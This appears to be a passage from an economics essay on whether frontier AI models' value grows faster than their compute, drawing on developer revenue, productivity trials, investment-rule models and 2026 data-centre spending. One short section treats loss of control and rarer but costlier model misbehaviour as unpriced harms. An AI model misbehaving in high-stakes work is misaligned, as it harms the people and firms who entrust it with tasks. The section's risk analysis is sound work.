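Customers appear to gain substantially. The price sensitivities that best fit developers' profit margins imply that a customer would be equally happy paying four to seven times as much for a model one standard deviation better. Zhu estimates, on a slightly different scale, that customers actually pay only 1.5 to 2.7 times as much for such an improvement.

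Share prices are weaker evidence. *AI Premium*, a 2026 study of a very large set of usage data, finds that shares that tend to rise when AI use grows have earned higher returns. A portfolio that bought the most exposed shares and bet against the least exposed ones earned 0.64 per cent a week. The effect was large for paid use of closed models and absent for open-weight use, and it extended well beyond technology companies. This is consistent with frontier models creating value for the firms that use them, but the extra return could also be a reward for holding risky shares.

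Zhang and Zhang's result is a modest argument for more investment. Their estimates of price sensitivity are uncertain because nobody has run an experiment that varies prices at random. The formula also holds rivals' plans fixed, although a simulation in which rivals respond gives a result in the same direction. Most importantly, the formula applies only to a small improvement on today's models, so a government can't use it to decide whether to subsidise a training run ten times as large. It also counts only the effects on developers and their customers.

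### Harm that no price includes

If a slightly better model also causes other people harm worth more than 17 per cent of the developer's gain, Zhang and Zhang's result reverses, and developers invest too much.

Misuse is the simplest case. A criminal who uses a model to write convincing phishing messages pays the normal price per token, which doesn't include the victims' losses. The cost of displacing workers is harder to measure. If an employer saves $60,000 by replacing a worker, the worker's lost wages are mostly a transfer to the employer or its customers. But months of unemployment, retraining and the loss of skills that took years to learn are real costs to society, and the price of the model doesn't include them either.

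Loss of control could be the largest cost and is the hardest to include in a price. Courts can make a company pay for some of the damage it does, which gives it a reason to be careful. But a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, so it has no financial reason to take the other $9 trillion into account, even if it estimates the risk correctly.

Better models should make fewer mistakes, but rarer misbehaviour can still do more harm in total. Fogelson and colleagues multiply its frequency, ε, by the damage that each instance does, which they suppose grows by a factor of r each year:

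expected harm after t years = ε × rᵗ

If a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of tasks and each failure costs $1,000, the expected harm is $10 per task. If a later model misbehaves in only 0.1 per cent of tasks, but people trust it with work where a failure costs $100,000, the expected harm rises to $100 per task, even though a safety benchmark that counted only failures would show a tenfold improvement.

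The damage may not have to grow very fast for this to happen. If misbehaviour became rarer as fast as the Chinchilla formula implies for ordinary errors, a 15-fold yearly increase in effective compute would cut its frequency by about a third each year. Expected harm per task would then rise if the damage from each failure grew by more than about 50 per cent a year, and total harm would rise faster as people used AI for more tasks. Nobody has measured r, and misbehaviour may not follow the same curve as ordinary errors. But if harm grew faster than the benefits, each new model could earn its developer more than the last while adding less to the welfare of everyone else.

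## What revenue, usage and productivity data show

According to figures the leading developers have published, OpenAI's revenue has grown roughly in proportion to its compute, and Anthropic's revenue has grown considerably faster than its compute. This is the most direct evidence on Altman's third observation, but it doesn't separate the value of better models from several other things that grew at the same time.

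### Revenue and compute at OpenAI and Anthropic

Friar's figures for OpenAI imply that the elasticity of revenue to computing capacity was 1.00 in 2024 and 1.04 in 2025, or about 1.02 overall. The figures are too heavily rounded for that small rise to mean anything. If OpenAI's capacity in 2023 was 0.15 gigawatts instead of 0.2, the overall elasticity would be 0.91, and if it was 0.25 gigawatts, the elasticity would be 1.14.

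The pattern has continued since. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. OpenAI's spending on compute is also roughly tripling each year, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You).

Anthropic's accounts became public with its share offering. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), revenue rose from $1.163 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, while compute costs rose from $2.334 billion to $8.945 billion. The elasticity of revenue with respect to compute costs was therefore almost 2.

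The quarterly figures are less regular. The table combines these totals with ratios from Parekh (2026), *AI*, and Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, and with unaudited third-quarter results from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Some entries are differences between totals, so they are approximate.

| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute cost ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute | Elasticity since the previous quarter |
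|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.40 | |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | 0.57 | 1.9 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 0.68 | 1.0 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.40 | 7 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.08 | 1.8 |
| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.72 | 0.7 |

Over the whole period, revenue rose 45-fold and compute costs about 10-fold, an elasticity of 1.6. But the elasticity went from 1 to 7 and then to 0.7 within a year, so it can't be a stable property of AI. In the first quarter of 2026, revenue more than doubled while compute costs rose by about 13 per cent, which suggests that customers were discovering something Anthropic had already built.

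These elasticities also compare revenue with spending on compute, whereas k compares value with effective compute. Anthropic's compute costs rose by 382 per cent, or 4.8-fold, in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). On the lower estimate of algorithmic progress, better chips and algorithms would have multiplied the effective compute a constant budget could buy by about 4.1. Effective compute therefore grew about 20-fold while revenue grew 12-fold, which lowers the elasticity from 1.6 to 0.84. If Anthropic's effective compute has been growing 225-fold a year, as METR's estimate of a doubled pace would imply, the elasticity is 0.46. The same correction, counting only better algorithms, lowers OpenAI's elasticity from 1.02 to 0.52.

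The correction is rough because it applies gains measured in training to all of a company's computing, but omitting it would credit the extra money with progress that would have come anyway.

### The best evidence for acceleration

Some of Anthropic's growth came from taking business from OpenAI, so You and Bye add the two companies' revenue together. Their combined annualised revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and then rose 3.5-fold by August 2026, from $30 billion to $105 billion. At that pace, it would grow about 6.5-fold in a year. Their growth sped up even though companies normally grow more slowly as they get bigger.

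If their joint spending on compute grew 3.5-fold in each of those years, the elasticity of revenue to effective compute was about 0.41 in 2024, 0.52 in 2025 and 0.70 in 2026. If Altman's claim is right, this elasticity should keep rising, though it could start well below 1. The rise is the best support for his claim in the revenue data.

However, this rise depends on effective compute growing at a steady rate. If it grew at METR's doubled pace in 2026, the elasticity for that year would be about 0.35, lower than in either of the previous two years. Three annual figures are also very few for identifying a curve.

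### Signs of a slowdown

Anthropic's growth slowed just after the August figures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue rose 47 per cent in the third quarter, down from 144 per cent in the second. Four quarters of 47 per cent growth would still multiply revenue by more than 4.6, but compute costs rose faster than revenue in the third quarter, by 78 per cent.

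Part of this is due to the price Anthropic paid for compute. About half of its compute bill was for capacity bought at short notice, which the company says costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, adds that Anthropic plans to replace the short-notice capacity with cheaper capacity as new data centres open. A premium of 54 per cent would be enough to bring the third-quarter elasticity back up to 1 if Anthropic had bought no short-notice compute in the second quarter, and the premium would have to be larger if it had bought some.

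Price cuts from new model versions and contractual discounts explain less. They reduced revenue growth by about $600 million, and adding that back raises the elasticity only from 0.66 to 0.72.

Mowshowitz gives a different reason, which is that Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' for a time. He says users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in the third quarter. If he is right about the models, a developer's revenue can slow even while its models keep improving, because customers compare them with the alternatives.

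In the spring, Friar denied that OpenAI was falling short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026) quotes her as saying that the company was beating its plan "at the highest level", though she wouldn't claim that it had hit every target. In August, OpenAI's revenue was still roughly tripling each year, as it had since 2023, so its growth rate was roughly steady.

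### How the ratio can mislead

Cunningham and colleagues define an elasticity as the effect of one input when the others stay fixed. At these companies the other inputs changed too, so the ratio of revenue growth to compute growth can be well above 1 even if better models are worth no more than earlier ones.

Revenue can grow faster than compute spending even if the model never changes, because the company spreads a fixed research cost over more customers. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion a year on research computing and 40 cents on serving each dollar of sales. If an advertising campaign raises its revenue from $5 billion to $50 billion, its compute bill rises from $7 billion to $25 billion, and the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute spending is 1.8. A young company with large research costs and few customers will nearly always show this pattern at first. In 2023, for example,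 Anthropic had revenue of $41 million and a compute bill of $433 million.

In this example compute also follows revenue, as it does in the loop that Friar describes. The accounts don't separate machines that serve customers from machines that train models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate compute, and gives a first snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Several years of such reports would let outsiders compare revenue with research compute alone.

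Friar believes that more compute between 2023 and 2025 would have brought in customers and revenue faster. That may well be true, since a company short of compute has to limit what its users can do. But this is a reason to buy more compute to run the present model, and it does not show how much more a better model would earn.

Serving models has become more efficient too. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If developers sold all of the extra output at an unchanged price, their sales would have an elasticity of 1.6 with respect to raw computing, the same as Anthropic's elasticity over the whole table. The match is partly luck, because Li measures the industry's capacity and the table covers one company's costs. But the calculation shows that an elasticity this large can arise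 without any change in the value of each unit of output.

New products and new habits also raise revenue. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest cause of Anthropic's revenue growth and adds that customers are using more tokens per task. Claude Code needed both a capable model and a well-designed tool for programmers. A competitor with an equally good model but no such tool might have earned much less. Using more tokens per task raises customers' bills whether or not the results are better.

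Other errors have the opposite effect. When a developer cuts its price, revenue can fall while customers gain. Training also comes before sales, so some of this quarter's compute goes into models that customers can't use yet. Comparing Anthropic's revenue with its compute costs two quarters earlier raises the elasticity over the year to the third quarter of 2026 from 1.6 to about 2.0.

### What a better test would look like

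A developer could learn much more from a staged release, in which a random half of its customers get a stronger model a month before the rest, at an unchanged price. Suppose the first group spends an average of $130 per customer that month and the second $105. Adoption, advertising and the season affect both groups equally, so the stronger model raised spending by about 24 per cent. If it took ten times the effective compute of the old one, the elasticity of spending with respect to effective compute is 0.09. For an elasticity of 1, the first group would have to spend ten times as much as the second.

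Spending would still miss some of the gain, because a lawyer who asks the same number of questions and gets better answers pays the same bill. To measure that gain, the developer could offer some customers discounts of random sizes to stay on the old model and see how large a discount they need before they accept. The test should also run for much longer than a month, since a firm may take a year to reorganise its work around a better model.

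Counting finished work would be better still. According to Estrada (2026), Friar herself argues that companies should judge AI by the work it completes, not by how many employees have a subscription or use it. A model that used twice as many tokens to do the same job would then cost more without scoring higher.

The closest public measure is Anthropic's net revenue retention, which companies normally calculate by comparing what last year's customers spend now with what they spent then. It was about 900 per cent in September 2026, so existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Total revenue rose 12-fold, which means most of the growth came from existing customers. But a firm that gave Claude to ten programmers last year and ninety this year would show the same ninefold increase even if the model hadn't changed.

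### Trials with workers

The Yale economist Ali Merali has come closer to the right test by measuring output instead of revenue. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), he had 300 professional translators do 1,800 tasks, using one of 13 language models or none. A tenfold increase in training compute made the translators 12.3 per cent faster and raised their earnings per minute, including quality bonuses, by 16.1 per cent. The elasticity of earnings per minute with respect to compute was therefore about 0.065. The less skilled translators gained about four times as much speed as the others.

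In a second experiment, published in late 2025, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own fields, again with one of 13 models. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8 per cent. Merali attributes 56 per cent of that reduction to more compute and the rest to better algorithms. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, the elasticity of output per hour with respect to effective compute would be only 0.03. Gains were smaller on tasks where the model had to use tools over several steps.

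These elasticities are far below any in the revenue data, and the experiments are much better designed. But the experiments also leave out most of the ways value could accelerate. Each participant had a fixed task that a person could finish in one sitting, so a better model could save no more than the time that task took. Nobody could use the model for a week-long project or take on work that had previously been too expensive. The results are probably right for a fixed list of ordinary tasks and too low for the economy as a whole, where people can change what they do.

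Most other trials compare one AI tool with no AI, so they can't show how much a better model adds. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed about 5,000 customer support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15 per cent. Beginners gained the most; experienced agents already knew much of what the assistant suggested.

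METR's early 2025 trial with experienced programmers had the opposite result. The 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use it, though they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. That error is a good reason to distrust the surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimate their own gains.

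The result is out of date. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and concluded that developers were probably now faster with AI. It couldn't measure the gain well because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Researchers will find it increasingly hard to recruit a comparison group for the work where AI helps most.

### The whole economy

If AI's value were accelerating strongly, productivity statistics should eventually show it. American businesses outside farming produced 2.1 per cent more per hour worked in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is a respectable rate, but at the low end of the range for the past two years, when AI models were much weaker.

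Total output looked stronger, growing at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent, but part of that growth was investment in AI itself. National accounts count the construction of a data centre as output, whether or not anyone ever uses it. This part of the growth reflects what companies are spending on AI, so it isn't evidence that the spending is worthwhile.

AI is still too small for its effect to stand out in productivity statistics. Suppose that half of the two companies' $105 billion comes from American firms, and that each dollar spent gives the buyer three dollars' worth of extra output. The extra output would be about $160 billion, or half a per cent of an economy that produces more than $30 trillion a year. Productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next for unrelated reasons. The statistics therefore rule out an enormous effect so far, but a threefold return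 to customers could go undetected.

Adopting AI also takes up working time before it saves any. When a firm spends a year rewriting its procedures and retraining its staff, official figures mostly don't count that work as output, so its measured productivity falls at first and rises later. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve. The effect is real, but supporters of almost any disappointing technology could appeal to it, so it should count in AI's favour only if the later rise appears.

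Free services leave a more permanent gap in the data. Someone who used to pay an adviser $200 and now gets equally good advice from a free chatbot is $200 better off, yet the adviser's lost fee lowers measured output. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). If each gained $3 a week beyond what they paid, the total would be about $109 billion a year, slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue. Almost all of this gain would be missing from productivity figures, and neither company could use it to repay its investors.

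## When it pays to keep multiplying investment

Spending on training can grow exponentially for years and still maximise profit, even with diminishing returns to compute. Better chips and algorithms keep lowering the price of effective compute, so a model that would be too expensive to train today may be worth training in two years.

### The rule for one developer

Let R be the number of dollars a developer spends on training, and E the amount of effective compute that each dollar buys. Over its life, and after the cost of running it, the model is worth

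V = A × (E × R)^k

to the developer. A stands for the size of the market. It is larger if there are more customers, if the developer keeps more of what they gain, or if the model stays ahead of its rivals for longer.

Spending 1 per cent more raises V by k per cent, so it pays as long as k × V is greater than R. If k is below 1, value grows more slowly than spending, and the best budget is the point where the two sides are equal:

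R = (k × A × E^k)^(1/(1−k))

The best budget therefore grows in proportion to A^(1/(1−k)) and to E^(k/(1−k)).

For example, suppose k is 0.5 and a model is worth $2 billion times the square root of its effective compute. If $1 billion buys one unit of effective compute, the best budget is $1 billion, which produces a model worth $2 billion. A second billion would add only $0.83 billion in value. If chips improve 1.37-fold and algorithms threefold over the next year, each dollar will then buy 4.11 times as much effective compute. The best budget will be $4.11 billion, for a model worth $8.22 billion. The developer is therefore right to quadruple its spending, even though returns diminish in both years.

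| k | Yearly growth in the best budget, market size fixed | Yearly growth if the market also grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 0.3 | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 0.5 | 4.1 times | 9.2 times |
| 0.7 | 27 times | 105 times |

So Altman's conclusion depends on E continuing to grow and k being high enough, not on super-exponential value. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, which means spending about 3.65 times as much each year after accounting for better chips. If the market stays fixed, that pace is right when k is about 0.48. If k is 0.3, the market would also have to grow by about 62 per cent a year.

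If value is linear in capability, the rule justifies much less investment. The best budget then depends only on the size of the market, so cheaper compute gives the developer no reason to spend more.

Amodei used similar reasoning in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He imagined a company that pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it for training. Raising that share to 70 per cent would cost another $20 billion and make the training run only 1.4 times as large. At 15 points per tenfold increase, that would add about two points on the Epoch index. Amodei thought the company might do better to spend the money on serving customers or hiring engineers.

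He also gave an example of a model that costs $1 billion to train, brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run. It earns $3 billion after running costs, so a slightly larger training budget would have paid off if k was above a third. Meanwhile, the company is spending $10 billion on the next model, so it loses money overall even though each model is profitable. If the next model comes a year later and the market stays the same size, the extra $9 billion pays for itself when k is above about 0.42.

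At the best budget, spending (R) equals k × V, so spending and value (V) grow at the same rate whatever k is. OpenAI's revenue and compute spending have both roughly tripled each year, which fits a k of 0.2 as well as a k of 0.8. Proportional growth is consistent with sensible investment, but we can't infer from it how strongly returns diminish.

Competition changes the level of spending more than its growth. At the elasticity of 0.76 calculated earlier using Zhang and Zhang's estimates, a developer whose rivals kept their spending fixed would be willing to spend up to 76 per cent of its model's value on training, far more than a monopolist with a k of 0.3. But if all developers spend this much, each developer's budget can grow only as fast as customers' total spending on AI.

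### When returns don't diminish

If k is exactly 1, every dollar spent on training earns the same amount. A developer should spend nothing if that amount is less than a dollar, and as much as it can if the amount is more than a dollar.

If k is greater than 1, small budgets can lose money while large ones make it. At a k of 1.2, if $1 billion of training produces a model worth only $500 million, the developer loses money on any budget below $32 billion. Above that, each additional dollar earns more than the one before, so no budget is best. The formula for the best budget still gives an answer of about $13 billion, but that is the budget with the largest loss.

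Something outside the formula then has to determine how fast investment grows, such as lenders' patience, the supply of chips, grid connections or the risk of bankruptcy. Scarcity can also bring back diminishing returns. If buying 1 per cent more compute raises its price by 0.2 per cent, spending has to rise by about 1.2 per cent. A k of 1.1 then becomes an elasticity of 0.92 with respect to dollars, which is below 1, so there is a best budget again.

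The size of the economy ultimately limits how far investment can grow. Amodei told Patel that the industry was adding perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts of compute in 2026, and that this figure was roughly tripling each year. On his rough numbers, the annual addition would reach 300 gigawatts in 2029, at a cost of $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. Two more triplings would bring the annual cost to between $27 trillion and $40 trillion, about as much as the United States now produces in a year. Amodei accepts that compute can't keep tripling, because he expects the economy to grow by perhaps 10 or 20 per cent a year even with a boost from AI.

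### Hao and Merrill's model

The rule treats k as given, but Hao and Merrill (May 2026) derive something close to it from customers' behaviour and the cost of computing.

In Hao and Merrill's model, each customer will pay for a language model only if its quality, q, meets that customer's threshold. The density of thresholds at quality q is proportional to 1/q^(1+γ), where the exponent γ (gamma) determines how quickly thresholds thin out as quality rises. The highest price anyone will pay for a token is proportional to the number of thresholds the language model meets. When γ is 0, thresholds thin out enough that this price grows only with the logarithm of quality. When γ is −1, thresholds are evenly spread and the price grows in proportion to quality, which is the fastest growth Hao and Merrill allow. The actual price also falls as the developer sells more tokens.

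Quality depends on the number of parameters, n, and the number of training tokens, d:

q = the smaller of a × n^α and b × d^β

Extra parameters are useless without extra data, and vice versa. The constants a and b measure how efficiently the developer uses parameters and data. Both exponents are about 0.3. The developer pays to train the model and to produce each token it sells. It chooses the model's size, the amount of data and the number of tokens to sell. It is a monopolist, so no rival can undercut it.

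A better model lets the developer sell more tokens and charge more for each. If the highest price anyone will pay doubles, and running costs are small, the developer sells twice as many tokens at twice the price, so revenue quadruples. Quality rises as compute to the power 0.15, because the developer has to increase parameters and data together. When γ is below zero, revenue therefore eventually grows as compute to the power 0.3 × |γ|.

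This exponent, k, is at most 0.3. It reaches that maximum when γ is −1, where ten times the compute doubles revenue. On Altman's scale, value is therefore exponential in capability for any γ below zero, but never super-exponential.

Hao and Merrill then calculate how fast the best training budget could grow. They don't solve for it exactly, but prove an upper bound on it:

budget ≤ constant × E^((1−αγ)/(1+αγ)) × a^(−2γ/(1+αγ))

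In this formula, E means only operations per dollar, and algorithmic progress enters through a and b. If chips improve 1.37-fold a year and algorithms threefold, the bound is 7.59-fold growth a year for a γ of −1. A separate theorem gives a bound of 4.11-fold growth a year for a γ of 0, the paper's default. Training compute grows fivefold a year, which exceeds the bound at a γ of 0 and equals it at a γ of about −0.77.

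### Problems with the comparison

The fivefold figure measures growth in operations, but the bounds are in dollars. Growth in dollars is about 3.65-fold, which moves the break-even γ from −0.77 to −0.62. At a γ of 0, growth is then below 4.11 instead of above it.

The two theorems also give different bounds where they should agree. As γ approaches 0, the first theorem's bound falls to 1.37-fold growth a year, but the second theorem's bound at 0 is 4.11-fold, even though customers' behaviour doesn't change suddenly there. Both theorems can be true, because an upper bound can be correct and still be much too high. Spending that stays under the bound may therefore still be excessive.

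When γ is 0, the best budget is proportional to the logarithm of quality, so it rises by roughly the same number of dollars each year rather than by a constant percentage. Hao and Merrill are therefore right that current growth is too fast when γ is 0, though their comparison of 5 with 4.11 doesn't establish it.

A more serious problem is how Hao and Merrill model algorithmic progress. Threefold progress a year means that a developer needs a third as much compute each year to reach the same quality. They represent this by tripling a × b each year. But a and b multiply quality, and in their formula the compute needed for a given quality is inversely proportional to (a × b)^(1/0.3). Tripling a × b therefore cuts the compute required by a factor of about 39. To cut it by a factor of 3, a × b should grow by only about 39 per cent a year.

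| Yearly growth in the training budget at a γ of −1 | Chips keep improving | Chips stop improving |
|---|---|---|
| Bound as published | 7.59 times | 4.66 times |
| Same formula, recomputed | 8.6 times | 4.8 times |
| Bound with algorithmic progress corrected | 2.9 times | 1.6 times |
| Best budget, solved directly with the same correction | 1.8 times | 1.6 times |

The corrected figure of 1.8 matches the simple rule at a k of 0.3, as expected. Even the corrected bound is below 3.65, so in this model developers are increasing their budgets too fast at every γ that Hao and Merrill allow. Current growth would be optimal only if price rose as about the 1.6th power of quality. Hao and Merrill mention a relation this steep as an unconventional choice for someone who thinks AI will be exceptionally transformative.

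The model leaves out market growth, which is an obvious reason to spend more. Hao and Merrill hold demand at each level of quality fixed, but new customers keep arriving and existing ones find new uses. A k of 0.3 requires the market to grow by 62 per cent a year, which looks modest beside the recent growth in developers' revenue. But some of that revenue growth came from better models, and nobody has separated that part from the growth of the market itself. A developer that relies on new customers to justify its budget also has to slow down once most potential customers have adopted AI.

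### If data or better chips run short

With a fixed amount of training text, D, the best budget in Hao and Merrill's model is proportional to D²/E. The developer trains an AI model just large enough to use all the text. Better chips make that training run cheaper but don't make a larger one worthwhile, so the best budget falls by 27 per cent a year. For training compute to grow fivefold each year, the developer would need 2.2 times as much text each year.

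That is too strict, because the model makes extra parameters worthless when data run out. The Chinchilla formula allows some substitution between parameters and data. Hao and Merrill themselves calculate that its elasticity of substitution is about 0.76, whereas their simplified version allows no substitution. Reinforcement learning also generates much of its own data. A shortage of text would still slow the growth of the best budget, but would not necessarily shrink the budget.

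A halt in chip progress would matter differently. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, the computer scientist Tim Dettmers argued in December 2025 that debates about AI neglect the physical reality of computation, and he expects chip improvements to stall. Turck (2026), in *The End of GPU Scaling?*, summarises the physical obstacle as the difficulty of moving data between memory and processor. According to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*, the number of transistors per unit of area at the best available price stagnated more than a decade ago. Computation per dollar has kept improving despite this.

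Dan Fu, who works on chip software, replied to Dettmers a week later. In Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that developers vastly underuse the chips they have, and that designing software and hardware together could raise performance another tenfold. That gain would equal about seven years of chip progress at the recent rate, but it could happen only once. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

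If chips stalled and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the best budget in a fixed market would grow 1.6-fold a year at a k of 0.3 and threefold at a k of 0.5. Spending would have to grow fivefold a year to keep multiplying training compute by five, which would require a k of about 0.59. So even if Dettmers is right about chips, investment could keep growing exponentially, but it would have to grow more slowly unless k is higher than Hao and Merrill think possible. Algorithmic progress might slow down too, since algorithms seem to improve faster at larger scale.

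### When revenue pays for the next model

So far we have assumed that the developer chooses its budget freely, but in practice much of the money for the next model comes from sales of the current one. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as an economic feedback loop, in which better AI raises revenue, revenue pays for more compute, and more compute produces better AI. The same loop could run through a whole economy, with GDP in place of one company's revenue.

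If a developer puts a constant share of its revenue into training, 1 per cent more compute brings in k per cent more revenue, which buys k per cent more compute for the next model. If k is 0.5, the first 1 per cent leads to another 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, for a total of 2 per cent. The general formula for the total is 1/(1−k), which also appears in the rule for the best budget. With a fixed market, a developer that always reinvests the same share therefore grows at the same rate as one that calculates its best budget each year. If k is above 1, the loop can keep accelerating even if chips and algorithms never improve again.

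The loop through revenue doesn't work alone, however. AI also speeds up research, and revenue buys computers for that research. Leaving out data, Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

research loop + k + (c × k) > 1

The research loop is the percentage by which algorithms improve further after a 1 per cent improvement. The second term represents revenue spent on training compute, and the third represents revenue spent on research compute. Here c is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research compute increases by 1 per cent.

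The earlier estimates for AI research give a rough example. If researchers and computers matter equally, and AI has made researchers four times as fast, the research loop is about 0.28 and c is 0.5. The sum passes 1 when k is above 0.48, coincidentally the same figure as for the current growth in spending. At a k of 0.3, the sum is 0.73, so each improvement leads to smaller ones.

Progress could therefore accelerate by itself even though customers' spending shows diminishing returns to compute. The combined elasticity of all the loops has to exceed 1, and k is only part of it.

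The condition doesn't show how fast this would happen. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop, which is plausible because a better algorithm can be used in the next training run, while a data centre takes years to build. They also assume that a single growing company doesn't push up the price of chips or data. If all the leading developers reinvest at once, they will probably push up those prices, and each dollar of revenue will buy less compute.

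### Ordering compute before the demand is known

A data centre takes one to two years to build or reserve, according to Fortune (2026). This delay lowers the present value of the revenue, which has the same effect on the best budget as a smaller market. At a cost of capital of 10 per cent a year, revenue that arrives two years late is worth 17 per cent less. If k is 0.5, that reduces the best budget by about a third, though the budget can still grow at the same rate from that lower level.

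The harder problem is that the developer has to guess how much compute it will need. If the best budget quadruples each year and compute takes two years to arrive, the developer has to order about 16 times what it needs now. Amodei illustrated the danger to Patel with Anthropic's growth. Annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026. If it kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and the company could order $1 trillion a year of compute to match. If revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "no hedge on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy. With fivefold annual growth, revenue would be only $250 billion.

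This explains how Amodei can expect extraordinarily capable AI within a few years and still order much less compute than that belief seems to justify. He is fairly confident about when the technology will arrive, but thinks the trillions in revenue might follow anywhere from one to five years later. Patel objected that such a system would be useful at once, because it could start its own companies or work on AI research. That may be right, but neither use would reliably bring in cash before the next payment was due.

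A developer that has bought too much compute can use the surplus for research. In Amodei's illustration, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute. Half of it serves customers, who pay $150 billion, and the other half trains models, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If customers want only half as much, the company loses $25 billion but has 50 per cent more compute for research. The extra research may pay off later, which makes overbuying less costly than it first appears, provided the company survives the loss.

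Cheaper compute next year is also a reason to wait. If effective compute per dollar grows 4.11-fold in a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $243 million next year. Training now costs an extra $757 million, so the model has to earn at least that much during the year gained, even if its lifetime earnings would exceed $1 billion. A developer with close rivals may still be right to train now, because a leading model typically loses most of its market share within a year.

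Waiting also lets a developer learn about demand before it commits the rest of its money. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open "option value". For example, a $100 billion data centre might be worth $180 billion if demand is strong and $40 billion if it is weak, with equal chances. Building it now yields an average profit of $10 billion and a possible loss of $60 billion. The developer could instead pay $20 billion now for the land and power connection, then $95 billion a year later only if demand is strong. If the delay costs it $20 billion of earnings, the average profit is $12.5 billion and the largest possible loss is $20 billion. If a rival uses that year to take customers and the delay costs $30 billion, the average profit falls to $7.5 billion, which is less than the average from building now.

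In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought much of its compute at short notice and paid a premium for the flexibility. A company that can buy this way has less need to order enough compute for the most optimistic forecast, but short-notice capacity may be unavailable when every developer wants it.

Option value can also favour a larger model, because building it helps the developer learn how quickly value grows. In the earlier example with invented figures, raising spending from $10 billion to $100 billion added $80 billion of value if k was rising, and only $10 billion if value was linear in capability. After the extra $90 billion of spending, the developer loses $10 billion in the first case and $80 billion in the second. But if k is rising, the next step adds $1,150 billion of value for an extra $900 billion, a gain of $250 billion. Since the developer can stop after the first step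 if the results are poor, the gamble is profitable on average if the chance that k is rising is better than one in four.

Someone who only half believes Altman's claim could therefore have good reason to build one more model. This assumes the developer can pay for the step after that. If it can't borrow the $900 billion, it loses $10 billion on the first step, even if Altman is right about the curve.

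## The 2026 build-out measured against the conditions

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet plan between $720 billion and $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, mostly on data centres for AI. Capital spending pays for things that last several years, such as buildings, power equipment and computers.

Amazon has the largest plan. It totals $220 billion, up from $128 billion in 2025, and includes robots, semiconductors and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Alphabet spent $132 billion in nine months and needs to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter to meet its plan (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Microsoft expects to spend about $170 billion (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).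 Meta forecasts spending of $135 billion to $145 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

The table also shows free cash flow, which is the cash a company's business brings in minus its capital spending.

| Company | Spending in Q3 2026 ($ billion) | Plan for 2026 ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.9 | 220 | −42.4 over twelve months |
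| Alphabet | 51.4 | 195–205 | −9.1 in the quarter |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 170 | Positive |
| Meta | 34.9 | 135–145 | −2.1 in the quarter |
| Total | 207.4 | 720–740 | |

### Why published totals differ

The low ends of the four plans add up to $720 billion, the same total as in Chang (2026), *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. Morgan Stanley expects the same companies to spend about $917 billion in 2026 on data centres alone. That is nearly $200 billion more than the plans' total, even though it leaves out Amazon's robots and satellites.

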